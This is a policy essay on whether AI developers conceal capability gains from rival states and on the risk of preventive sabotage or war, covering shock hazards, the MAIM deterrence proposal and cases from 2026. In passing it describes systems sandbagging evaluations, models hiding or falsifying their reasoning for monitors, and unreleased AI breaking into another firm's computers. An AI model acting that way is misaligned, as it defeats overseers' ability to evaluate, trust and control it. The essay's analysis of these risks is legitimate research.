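# Concealing AI progress from rivals and the risk of preventive attack

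## What would be hidden, from whom, and what is a shock hazard?

Concealing AI progress means keeping outsiders from learning that an AI system exists, how capable it is, or how fast its developer is improving it. Companies routinely hide research from their competitors. People who study war or AI policy have a narrower case in mind, in which a company or a state hides a large gain so that no rival becomes alarmed and responds with sabotage, a military strike or war. Whether hiding would prevent such responses is an open question. Arguments about it draw on the theory of arms races, the history of nuclear weapons and forecasts of how quickly AI will improve.

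Suppose a company has trained a new AI system but not released it. Its engineers use it for the company's own research, and after a few weeks they find that experiments that once took a month now take three days. Nobody outside the company knows this, so it can announce the result, say nothing, or say something misleading. It has to choose soon, because the system is already helping to build its successor.

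The company is invented, but its situation is close to present practice. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced AI systems to appear first in internal deployment, which means use only inside the organisation that developed them. According to figures from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Outsiders know these numbers because Anthropic chose to publish them. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the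 use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify which indicators the company must report.

### Three kinds of hiding, four audiences

Withholding means keeping a system unreleased while outsiders know that it exists and roughly what it can do. The company in the example would be withholding if it announced that its system had cut a month's work to three days and that no customer would get it. Secrecy means keeping the existence, level or pace of a capability unknown to outsiders, which a developer can often do by saying nothing. Understatement means giving out false or misleading information that makes the system look weaker than it is, which takes more effort than staying silent.

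*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal post on how a company might hide such a gain, gives examples of secrecy and understatement. For secrecy, a company can skip the tests that would show what its system can do. For understatement, it can run the tests and have the system do badly on purpose (usually called sandbagging), or tell the public that the model misbehaves and needs more work before release. "Concealment" covers both secrecy and understatement. Withholding counts as concealment only when keeping a system off the market also hides how capable it is.

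A developer can also hide some facts about a system while disclosing others. It can hide that the system exists, how capable it is, or how quickly its systems are improving. Outsiders may know that a model exists, for example, but take it for an ordinary coding assistant. Hiding the pace of improvement matters more as progress speeds up. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) puts the lag between a company's internal systems and its public ones at about 1.2 months, with an 80 percent range from roughly a week to six months. At the speed of 2025, a lag of that length hid little. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of the full automation of AI research, if no bottleneck intervened. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so the same 1.2-month lag would conceal a year's worth of gains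 even if developers were no more secretive than before.

The fourth thing is intended use, which differs from the others because there may be no fact yet to hide. Even a company that lets an inspector examine its system cannot show what its government will want to do with that system in three years.

As for whom a developer might hide things from, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives reasons for each of four audiences:

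- Foreign states might steal the system and close the gap.
- Competing companies might redouble their efforts on learning that the race was nearly decided.
- The developer's own government might slow the project, shut it down or take it over.
- The public might panic about catastrophe or lost jobs and press the government to do one of those things.

Only the first audience is likely to start a war, but what one audience learns tends to reach the others. A public announcement reaches all four at once. A confidential briefing to the developer's own government keeps the news from the public, but a foreign intelligence service that hears of the briefing may conclude that it is watching a military project. Some rivals will think so even without a briefing, because a company that regards itself as a private business may look like an arm of the state from abroad. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell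 and Guest, 2026) reports that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program outplayed the best humans at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievement as an extension of American state power.

Hiding AI progress also creates risks at home. Stix and colleagues worry that a company whose internal systems improve unseen could accumulate economic and political power before any democratic institution could check it. That risk would remain even if secrecy prevented conflict between countries.

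### Why a rival might want to act

The cut from a month to three days is alarming because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research. The invented company would be in an intelligence explosion if its next system cut the three days to a few hours and the one after that cut them to minutes.

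Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after full automation. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and progress accelerates while *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. The data behind those estimates are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the process whatever the value of *r*. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

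A state that went through an intelligence explosion first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest describe as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. For example, its AI might be able to find every one of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, so that the rival could no longer threaten retaliation. Patell and Guest stress that this would be very hard to achieve, because the leading state would have to push the expected damage from retaliation below the level it finds unbearable, and a single submarine that escaped could be enough to prevent that. But they also argue that there is a danger of war even before it is clear whether such an advantage is technically possible, since a rival that believes in the threat may act on that belief.

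Preventive action is sabotage, a strike or war meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A standard example is Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring its first nuclear weapon. Pre-emptive action is taken against a rival believed to be about to attack. The usual example is from June 1967, when Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both, as Chan and colleagues do when they warn that rivals may act against a state whose modest military lead is becoming decisive. With AI, the distinction matters for timing, because a preventive attacker need not wait for signs of hostile intent and may prefer to act early. The threat of sabotage is also the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime that *Promoting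 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises as not credible.

The commitment problem is the standard explanation for why a state might attack a rising rival instead of bargaining with it. The rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength, so the other may prefer to fight now. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. By fighting today, the declining state could win half of it but would lose 10 in the fighting, so it should accept any lasting share above 40. Next year, the rising state will be strong enough to leave it with 5. The rising state can sincerely promise the declining state a permanent 45, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. Better information would not help, because each state in this example already knows everything about the other.

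Patell and Guest add two difficulties that advanced AI makes worse. A penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy today but seem trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because governments change and because the prospect of dominance may make a restrained government less restrained.

The security dilemma is a different problem, and it can arise between states that both want only to be safe. One state's steps to protect itself make the other less secure, the other responds, and both end up worse off. A country might automate AI research to defend its networks against intrusion. Its neighbour, unable to tell a defensive system from an offensive one, would have reason to build its own or try to disable the first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted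 as easily as planes and missiles, and that current measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same evidence could disagree about who is ahead.

### The shock hazard

A shock is a sudden event, such as a war or the sabotage of data centres, that disrupts otherwise smooth AI progress. The shock hazard is the chance per unit of time that a shock happens, given that none has happened yet. Engineers use the same idea for light bulbs, where the hazard in the tenth month is the chance that a bulb that has lasted until then burns out during that month.

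Suppose the shock hazard is 0.04 per year. Each month then carries a chance of about a third of one percent, and a 99.67 percent chance of passing quietly. For two years to pass quietly, 24 such months must follow one another, and 0.9967 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 0.923. Cutting the time into ever smaller slices leads to a general formula. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of at least one shock in *T* years is

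1 − exp(−*hT*),

where exp(−*hT*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power −*hT* and stands for the chance of no shock at all. With *h* = 0.04 and *T* = 2, *hT* is 0.08, exp(−0.08) is 0.923, and the chance of a shock is 7.7 percent. It falls slightly short of 8 because the formula counts the first shock only. The value 0.04 is an illustration; no body of data yields it.

Forecasts of AI progress usually leave this chance out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from a measured trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It then adjusts for the growth of computing power and research labour, the automation of coding, and improvements in AI's ability to choose research directions. None of those inputs covers a foreign government's decision to cut a power line, and the trend includes no such episode from which to estimate a rate. Lifland and Jurkovic state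 that their forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe such as nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Those assumptions are sensible for studying the technology, but the resulting dates hold only if no such disruption occurs.

With Lifland's preferred settings, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a 43 percent chance that AI passes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) within three years. A rough correction, which assumes that a shock would halt the process and that *h* is 0.04 throughout, lowers that chance to between 38 and 43 percent. This change is small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecast.

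Holding the hazard constant throughout makes faster progress look safer simply because it is over sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses 18 months as the time a laboratory at full speed needs to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At a constant 0.04 a year, the chance of a shock is 5.8 percent over 18 months and 7.7 percent over two years. Few people who worry about preventive war would accept that faster progress is safer, because a faster rise shifts more power in less time, which is what a rival should fear under the commitment problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a hazard that accrues monthly at a rate that depends on how capable the AI in use is. That hazard comes from the AI system rather than a foreign attack, but the shock hazard could well have the same form.

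The hazard could also depend on what rivals believe, unlike the hazard of a light bulb. Two companies with identical systems would face different hazards if a foreign government had found out about only one of them. A third company with no such system might still suffer a mistaken attack, meaning a preventive attack on a state that was not building the feared capability. Rendall and colleagues think that a nuclear-armed state is most likely to risk war when its rival's leading AIs are evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. On that view, the company in the example has good reason to keep quiet.

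Patell and Guest give a reason against concealment. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival's sovereignty. A modest increase in the rival's confidence that the leading state would not do this might be enough to keep it from attacking. Silence does not increase that confidence. A developer that hides its progress also gives up most of its means of showing that there is less to fear than the rival imagines, and it creates a secret that the rival could discover.

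So concealment may remove a provocation, but it also removes reassurance and leaves a secret that can come out. Whether it lowers or raises the hazard *h* depends on which effect is larger. Halving *h* to 0.02 would lower the two-year chance of a shock from 7.7 to 3.9 percent, while doubling it to 0.08 would raise that chance to 14.8 percent. If *h* is very small to begin with, as Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggest for preventive war, even doubling it would add little risk.

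## Do developers hide AI gains, and is fear of provoking rivals the reason?

Developers do keep their best AI systems to themselves for a time, and sometimes they don't disclose that the systems exist. Stix and colleagues collected the examples publicly known in early 2025. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, guesses in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a much shorter lag of 1.2 months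 between internal and public systems. Neither figure deserves much weight, because there is so little public data.

From outside, a company still testing a model looks much like one hiding a model from a foreign government. The reason for the silence still matters to the shock hazard. If developers keep quiet for commercial reasons, they won't weigh any effect on the chance of war when deciding whether to speak.

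### Why keep a gain quiet?

The simplest motive for keeping a system in-house is that a good enough one is worth more inside the company than outside it. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive staff. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and they expect the income from selling access to be small by comparison. Selling the system would also give competitors the same help. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that only its staff could use. A company can restrict a system to its staff for these reasons without hiding that it exists.

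News of an AI advance can spur competitors even if they have no access to the system. Stix and colleagues think that companies might therefore stop sharing information about their best systems, which would slow the race for a while. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, may do the same by design. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, so it will probably keep the systems it builds along the way internal.

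The risk of theft gives developers another reason to keep quiet about their progress. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign state may find stealing an American model far more attractive than building one, since a training run costs close to a billion dollars and needs chips that export controls aim to deny it. The thief would have to take an internal model to reach the frontier, because public models are some months behind. Security has failed before. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models, and in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal xAI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, concedes in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some security through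 obscurity. But METR's main argument is that people outside a company have a right to know how it manages the risk from its internal models, because they bear part of that risk.

A company may also fear that its own government will take it over or force it to halt its work. Kokotajlo expects that the leaders of a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, will worry about a public backlash and an order to stop. He says the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding.

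Yet Kokotajlo expects the same leaders to confide in the White House. If they didn't tell the president and an employee then revealed the secret, the president might shut the project down. A president who already knew would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. Telling the White House would also make the project look more military from abroad.

Safety is the motive companies give most readily. A company has good reason not to sell a model that can break into computers or that it cannot yet control, but these dangers are usually no reason to hide the model's existence.

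Fear of a foreign attack is harder to find in these writings. The informal post on secret intelligence explosions treats foreign states as possible thieves and as spies who would probably find out anyway. AI Frontiers adds saboteurs, who might tamper with a model during development so that it misbehaves later, but recommends better security and more disclosure to Washington. Kokotajlo comes closest to describing this fear. He predicts that project leaders will have enemies at home and abroad, may fear anything that slows them down, and will prefer those enemies to know nothing. Sabotage would fit that description, though he does not mention it explicitly.

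The motives call for hiding different things, so what companies actually hide gives some evidence of what moves them.

| Motive | What the developer must hide or hold back | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best system for its own research | Access to the system | Customers and competitors |
| Not spurring competitors | How capable the system is and how fast it improves | Competitors |
| Preventing theft | The model's files and the methods behind it, sometimes its existence | Spies and hackers |
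| Escaping a takeover or a forced halt | Capability, pace and accidents | Its own government and the public |
| Preventing misuse | Access to the system | Criminals and hostile states |
| Avoiding preventive action | Existence, capability and pace | Foreign states |

When a company boasts about an unreleased model, the boast counts against fear of attack as the motive for not releasing it, because publicly describing what the system can do is what would provoke a foreign strike. The boast is compatible with fear of theft, since a company can describe what a system does while guarding its files. It is also compatible with wanting to prevent misuse or to keep the system for research.

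### Why show it?

Companies have built mostly in public so far, and the informal post offers some guesses about why. Their founders seem to like shipping products, and a famous product attracts good staff. Investors care about users and revenue, and OpenAI, which raised $40 billion in March 2025, could not have shown them hundreds of millions of users if its product had been secret. Customers would also matter for training if powerful models turn out to need large numbers of real interactions to learn from.

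A developer may also want help from its government. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could tell officials about its internal systems in exchange for energy and better security. Only a small group would receive this information, so the company could still keep it secret from everyone else.

A state that thinks its AI makes it stronger has a reason to let rivals see some of it, because a capability that nobody knows about cannot deter an attack. But a demonstration that deters one government may frighten another, and the state cannot be sure in advance which effect it will have.

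Some of these reasons for openness would weaken as AI took over research. A company that delegates most of its work to AI has less need to impress job applicants. It would still need money, and the informal post estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between 70 million and 2 trillion dollars, with 10 to 100 billion as a working range. Private backers have paid for single projects on that scale. The Channel Tunnel cost about 21 billion dollars at current values, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost 54 billion. A company could also keep selling weaker models to pay for the hidden one, or ask a government to pay. These comparisons show that the sums are not absurd, but the tunnel's backers knew what they were funding, so its example does not show that investors would give 50 billion dollars to a project they could not discuss.

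### Could an intelligence explosion happen in secret?

The argument that an AGI project could stay secret depends mainly on AI doing much of the research. Kokotajlo argues that fewer people could then know about the project, whereas large secret projects usually leak because many people know about them. He mentions two at Google, Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (an AI project for the Pentagon), which both became public in 2018 while Google's staff were arguing over them.

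Unlike human workers, AI workers also do not go home in the evening or change employers, and they have no legal rights that limit how closely a company may watch them. A government could impose extreme secrecy on human scientists, but this would cost money and reduce productivity, and many of the scientists would hate it. Most of these problems disappear with AI systems. The informal post therefore predicts that a mostly AI workforce will make secrecy easier, with a small group of people directing a very large number of AI systems and other employees knowing less than they do now.

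An employee who did speak out might not convince anyone. The claim that a company's AI is massively speeding up its research sounds like the advertising the public has already heard. Internal papers or records of the AI at work would be better evidence, but the employee would have to get hold of them. If the period of rapid progress lasted only a few months, it might end while the public was still arguing about the claim.

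One objection is that no such jump will occur. AI will improve steadily, competitors with slightly worse but much cheaper models will do most of the same work, and the leader's last bit of extra intelligence will be worth less than the argument assumes. The reply is that steady progress inside a company can look like a jump from outside. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and keeps to that schedule when its internal progress becomes three times as fast. Its researchers see gradual improvement every week, but its customers see each new model improve three times as much as usual. I think the reply is right about how progress would look from outside, but it doesn't answer the point about competitors, who may be only a few months behind.

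The informal post calls a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, though plausible and worrying. Events in 2026 give two reasons to lean towards unlikely. More than two dozen people spoke to the news site Axios about unreleased models for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), so AI companies still employ many people who know about such models and will talk about them. Mills also attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to unreleased AI. Companies can monitor an AI workforce closely, but a system that breaks into another firm's computers reveals its existence even if its developer wanted to keep it secret.

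### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He reasoned that announcements would make rivals race harder, and that the winner of an intense race would be someone who had cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power and resources. On this view, a company that reached a milestone would do better to keep it quiet.

He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and an announcement cannot speed rivals up much if they are already going about as fast as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, whatever the American public is told. His example is again the Manhattan Project, which kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than American legislators did. Secrecy of that kind excludes people who might have corrected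 the project's mistakes without stopping the rival from learning about it.

Two other changes in Kokotajlo's views have less to do with rivals. He used to think of openness as giving away a model's files and code, but he now favours a middle course in which the public knows what the latest systems can do while the files stay locked up. He had also assumed that power would be safe if good people got to AGI first, but he now expects even good people to be tempted. He thinks that if only a few dozen people check whether a new system is trustworthy, they will probably miss something. He would like companies to publish their internal test scores past a certain level, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies themselves use, and explain publicly why they believe those models are safe. He says he is not confident in any of this, least of all the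 particular policies.

The claim that rivals cannot race harder does little to answer the worry about preventive attack. If anything, a rival that is already racing as hard as it can, and learns it is still falling behind, has more reason to consider sabotage than one that could still speed up. The claim that Beijing will know anyway is more relevant, because if it is true, keeping progress from the public gives no protection from attack. But that claim is a prediction based mostly on one famous case of espionage, and it is easier to learn that a project exists than to learn how far it has got.

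### What companies held back in 2026

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February and published its account of the model six weeks later, on 7 April. A risk report that Anthropic also published on 24 February discussed no model more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6, so its readers had outdated information for some weeks.

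Anthropic then withheld the model but hid fairly little about it. It offered access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. At the same time, it published a document of more than 240 pages describing what the model could do, including its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also wrote that the model's gains were above the earlier trend. It attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that AI was not yet compressing two years of progress into one.

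Anthropic mainly cited the danger of cyberattacks, because the skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison found the risk credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade. He also quotes Anthropic's longer-term aim of giving ordinary users models of this class once it had better safeguards. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and again gave the model's powerful capabilities as the reason for the arrangement.

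Anthropic benefited from the model while others could not buy it. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reproduces a passage in which the company reports using the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human supervision than earlier models had. That fits both the research motive in the table above and the safety motive, and the public facts do not distinguish between them. They do count against a wish to avoid alarming foreign governments, because a company with that wish would not have advertised that its model could break into the world's main operating systems. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that, after the announcement, Chinese officials were privately anxious that the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. Such anxiety is far from a plan to attack, but it concerned a model that Anthropic had announced and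 that China could not get.

The mathematical results follow a similar pattern. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) presented work by an "unreleased research version of Claude" on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros obey the hypothesis, and the model raised that figure to 67.2 percent. Anthropic published the paper and a proof that a computer could check, but gave no reason in the opening of its announcement for not releasing the model.

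Anthropic added that it did not expect the techniques behind this result to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Just over three months later, on 20 November, its mathematician Levent Alpöge announced such a proof, found with Claude. The August remark was presumably an honest forecast about those techniques, but a foreign analyst who had used it to predict what the model would do next would have been wrong. This suggests that outsiders can underestimate a system even when no one is hiding its abilities.

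Alpöge reached the result late on a Sunday night and announced it that Friday. He called the timing "horrible" but said he could not have lived with waiting longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). A great discovery is hard to keep quiet when the people involved have wanted to make it since they were students. Outsiders could also confirm the proof without the model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check on university computers that accepted all 175,187 of the proof's files the next day.

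OpenAI disclosed more about how it got its results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that in October the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, the same one that had produced its proof on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow a month earlier. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and the average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Those figures may worry a rival government more than the theorems do, since they imply that OpenAI could do the same again whenever it liked. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly. The objection it met came from mathematicians, as an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models because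 the companies might get ahead of everyone else in the field.

The models that Mills described on 24 November are closer to real secrecy. Her sources, who were anonymous insiders, said that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that employees were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only or even to stop training them. The public had no system card or test scores to measure the gap by. The sources gave loss of control as the reason, saying that some of the strongest models concealed their reasoning or wrote out a false version of it for their monitors, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow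 down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Those employees feared that their executives would release models for profit, which is the opposite of concealment. *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks companies have been slowing their releases and adding overcautious filters to calm regulators, while the gap between internal and public models widens. This is one analyst's view, reported second-hand, but if he is right, the companies are responding to regulators in Washington rather than to fear of provoking Beijing.

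Neither company, nor any employee Mills quotes, mentions fear of provoking a rival state. No other developer or official appears to have publicly given this as a reason for keeping an AI gain quiet. The reports also reached China, where a user of the large portal 凤凰网 retold Mills's article at length two days after it appeared, in *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), under a headline about AI's "Oppenheimer moment".

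This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that hid a system to avoid a foreign attack would be foolish to say so, and a case of successful hiding would not be on the record. The cases of 2026 show only that any fear the companies have of foreign attack did not stop them from advertising some of their most impressive results.

### Government projects

States have longer experience of secrecy than AI companies, and more obvious reasons to fear attack. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Although the original Manhattan Project was secret, the commission put this proposal at the top of a public report, which China could read. It called for funding, long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, and priority for their supplies.

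Congress had not created such a programme by the end of 2025. The closest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin that November, in an order that again invoked the Manhattan Project. But the mission is meant to speed up scientific research by connecting government supercomputers, data and AI models, and the administration publicized it. The joint project Kokotajlo foresees between company leaders and White House officials, known to only a few dozen people, remains a forecast.

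Some AI work is classified. The Pentagon has used AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven since 2017, and in 2025 it signed contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has also built versions of Claude for agencies that handle classified information. The public knows who supplies the models but very little about what the agencies do with them. Military and intelligence agencies ordinarily keep such details secret to protect operations and sources. No public evidence establishes that a government has gone further and secretly trained a model more capable than any company's.

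China offers the clearest sign of a state trying to keep its AI progress from a rival. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information about the country's progress, or that US authorities might detain an executive to use in bargaining. Neither concern was about China being attacked for getting ahead.

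China's public line on releasing models has instead favored openness. Stan describes a year in which China offered the world cheap, open AI and presented itself as the country that shares the technology. Chinese developers have published the files of many of their strongest models, which lets foreigners test them directly. But an American analyst cannot tell from a published model whether its developer has withheld a better one.

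## Would a rival attack if it saw the gain?

Hiding an AI gain to avoid an attack makes sense only if a rival that saw the gain might well attack. Opinions differ widely on whether one would. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. Burdette and Demelash, writing for the RAND Corporation, think war over AI is unlikely. They differ partly because the first group has sabotage in mind and the second has war, and a state can sabotage a rival's training run without bombing anything.

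### From spying to bombing

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival may lose control of its AI, which could endanger everyone, or may keep control and use the AI to dominate. Even a government that trusted its rival's intentions would still worry about loss of control. They conclude that states will disable threatening projects before completion, and that each state, knowing this, will hold back from a bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the position of the AI powers.

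The attacks they have in mind form a ladder:

- Espionage: spies read a developer's internal messages and get into its buildings and its staff's devices.
- Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model files or chips, so that the finished system disappoints.
- Overt cyberattack: hackers delete code or knock out a data centre's cooling or power, and the victim can see that someone did it.
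- Physical attack: missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the power plants that feed them.
- Wider hostilities: the attacker hits many data centres at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues' model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training a large AI system is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers whose new model turned out worse than expected might never suspect an attack. A physical attack would be harder to disguise but harder to stop. The researchers say no above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would multiply the construction time by three to five and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

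Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer gains little by staying silent. Espionage is the first step on their escalation ladder, and they believe that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. They are equally doubtful that a government project could stay secret. In their example, the United States runs a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a desert compound. Satellites would easily see it, and they expect that China would act against it rather than wait.

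*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence also implies that rivals would attack to stop it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their survival, because a system that could defeat their nuclear deterrent would leave them at America's mercy. They would have to attack before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman do not claim that the assumptions are true, so their conclusion applies only to people who accept them.

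An attack on a nuclear power could be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might expect to contain a limited attack, using cyber operations or conventional weapons, because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance of subjugation if it does nothing. It thinks a limited strike carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war and, if no such war follows, a 60 percent chance of stopping the project. Striking then leaves a 28 percent chance of nuclear war or subjugation, against 50 percent for waiting. If the rival had put the chance of subjugation at only 10 percent, waiting would have been safer, at 10 percent against almost 14. The choice therefore depends heavily on what the rival believes about the AI.

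Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals may not have grasped what superintelligence would mean, they may be misled about how far the project has got, or they may think they can win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the second way, concealment, could work for a project of the necessary size. They also point out that tight security makes the work easier to destroy in one attack, because it gathers the work in a few closely guarded places. If security is poor, a rival may be able to keep pace by stealing the research, which gives it less reason to fight.

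### Could an attack stop the project?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, restates objections to MAIM that he first made with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Their first objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to strike. A state that expected an attack might also speed up its AI work, because it could block the attack once it had superintelligence. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's AI work with something close to paranoia.

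Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of this in their original paper. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to develop more ways of disrupting AI projects by hacking so that no one has to resort to missiles. Ruining one training run would require hitting far fewer targets than crippling a country's whole AI industry. To supply the missing line, they would have governments spell out in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, much as nuclear powers once mapped the steps that led to a launch. That would make MAIM less prone to accidents, but it assumes that two governments that distrust each other can agree on what a threatening project looks like.

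It is also unclear, according to Rendall and colleagues, whether cyberattacks would eliminate a rival's AI programme. They refer readers to people on both sides of the question, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out to identify the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney state their view in the title of a 2025 post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

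The easier methods of attack mostly just delay the developer. A developer that discovers a corrupted training run can restart from an earlier copy, losing some weeks or months. The attacker must then break in again while the developer is watching for it. Destroying the data centres would cause a longer delay, but it could start a war. Burdette and Demelash could therefore be right about war while Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage. The two cases differ a good deal for the shock hazard. Covert sabotage might happen several times with outsiders noticing at most a disappointing model, whereas a successful strike on the main data centres could stop progress for years.

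In March 2026, while in conflict with the United States, Iran struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The strikes make it easier to imagine a military planner targeting an AI company's buildings. They are weaker evidence about preventive attack, because the conflict was already under way and neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons.

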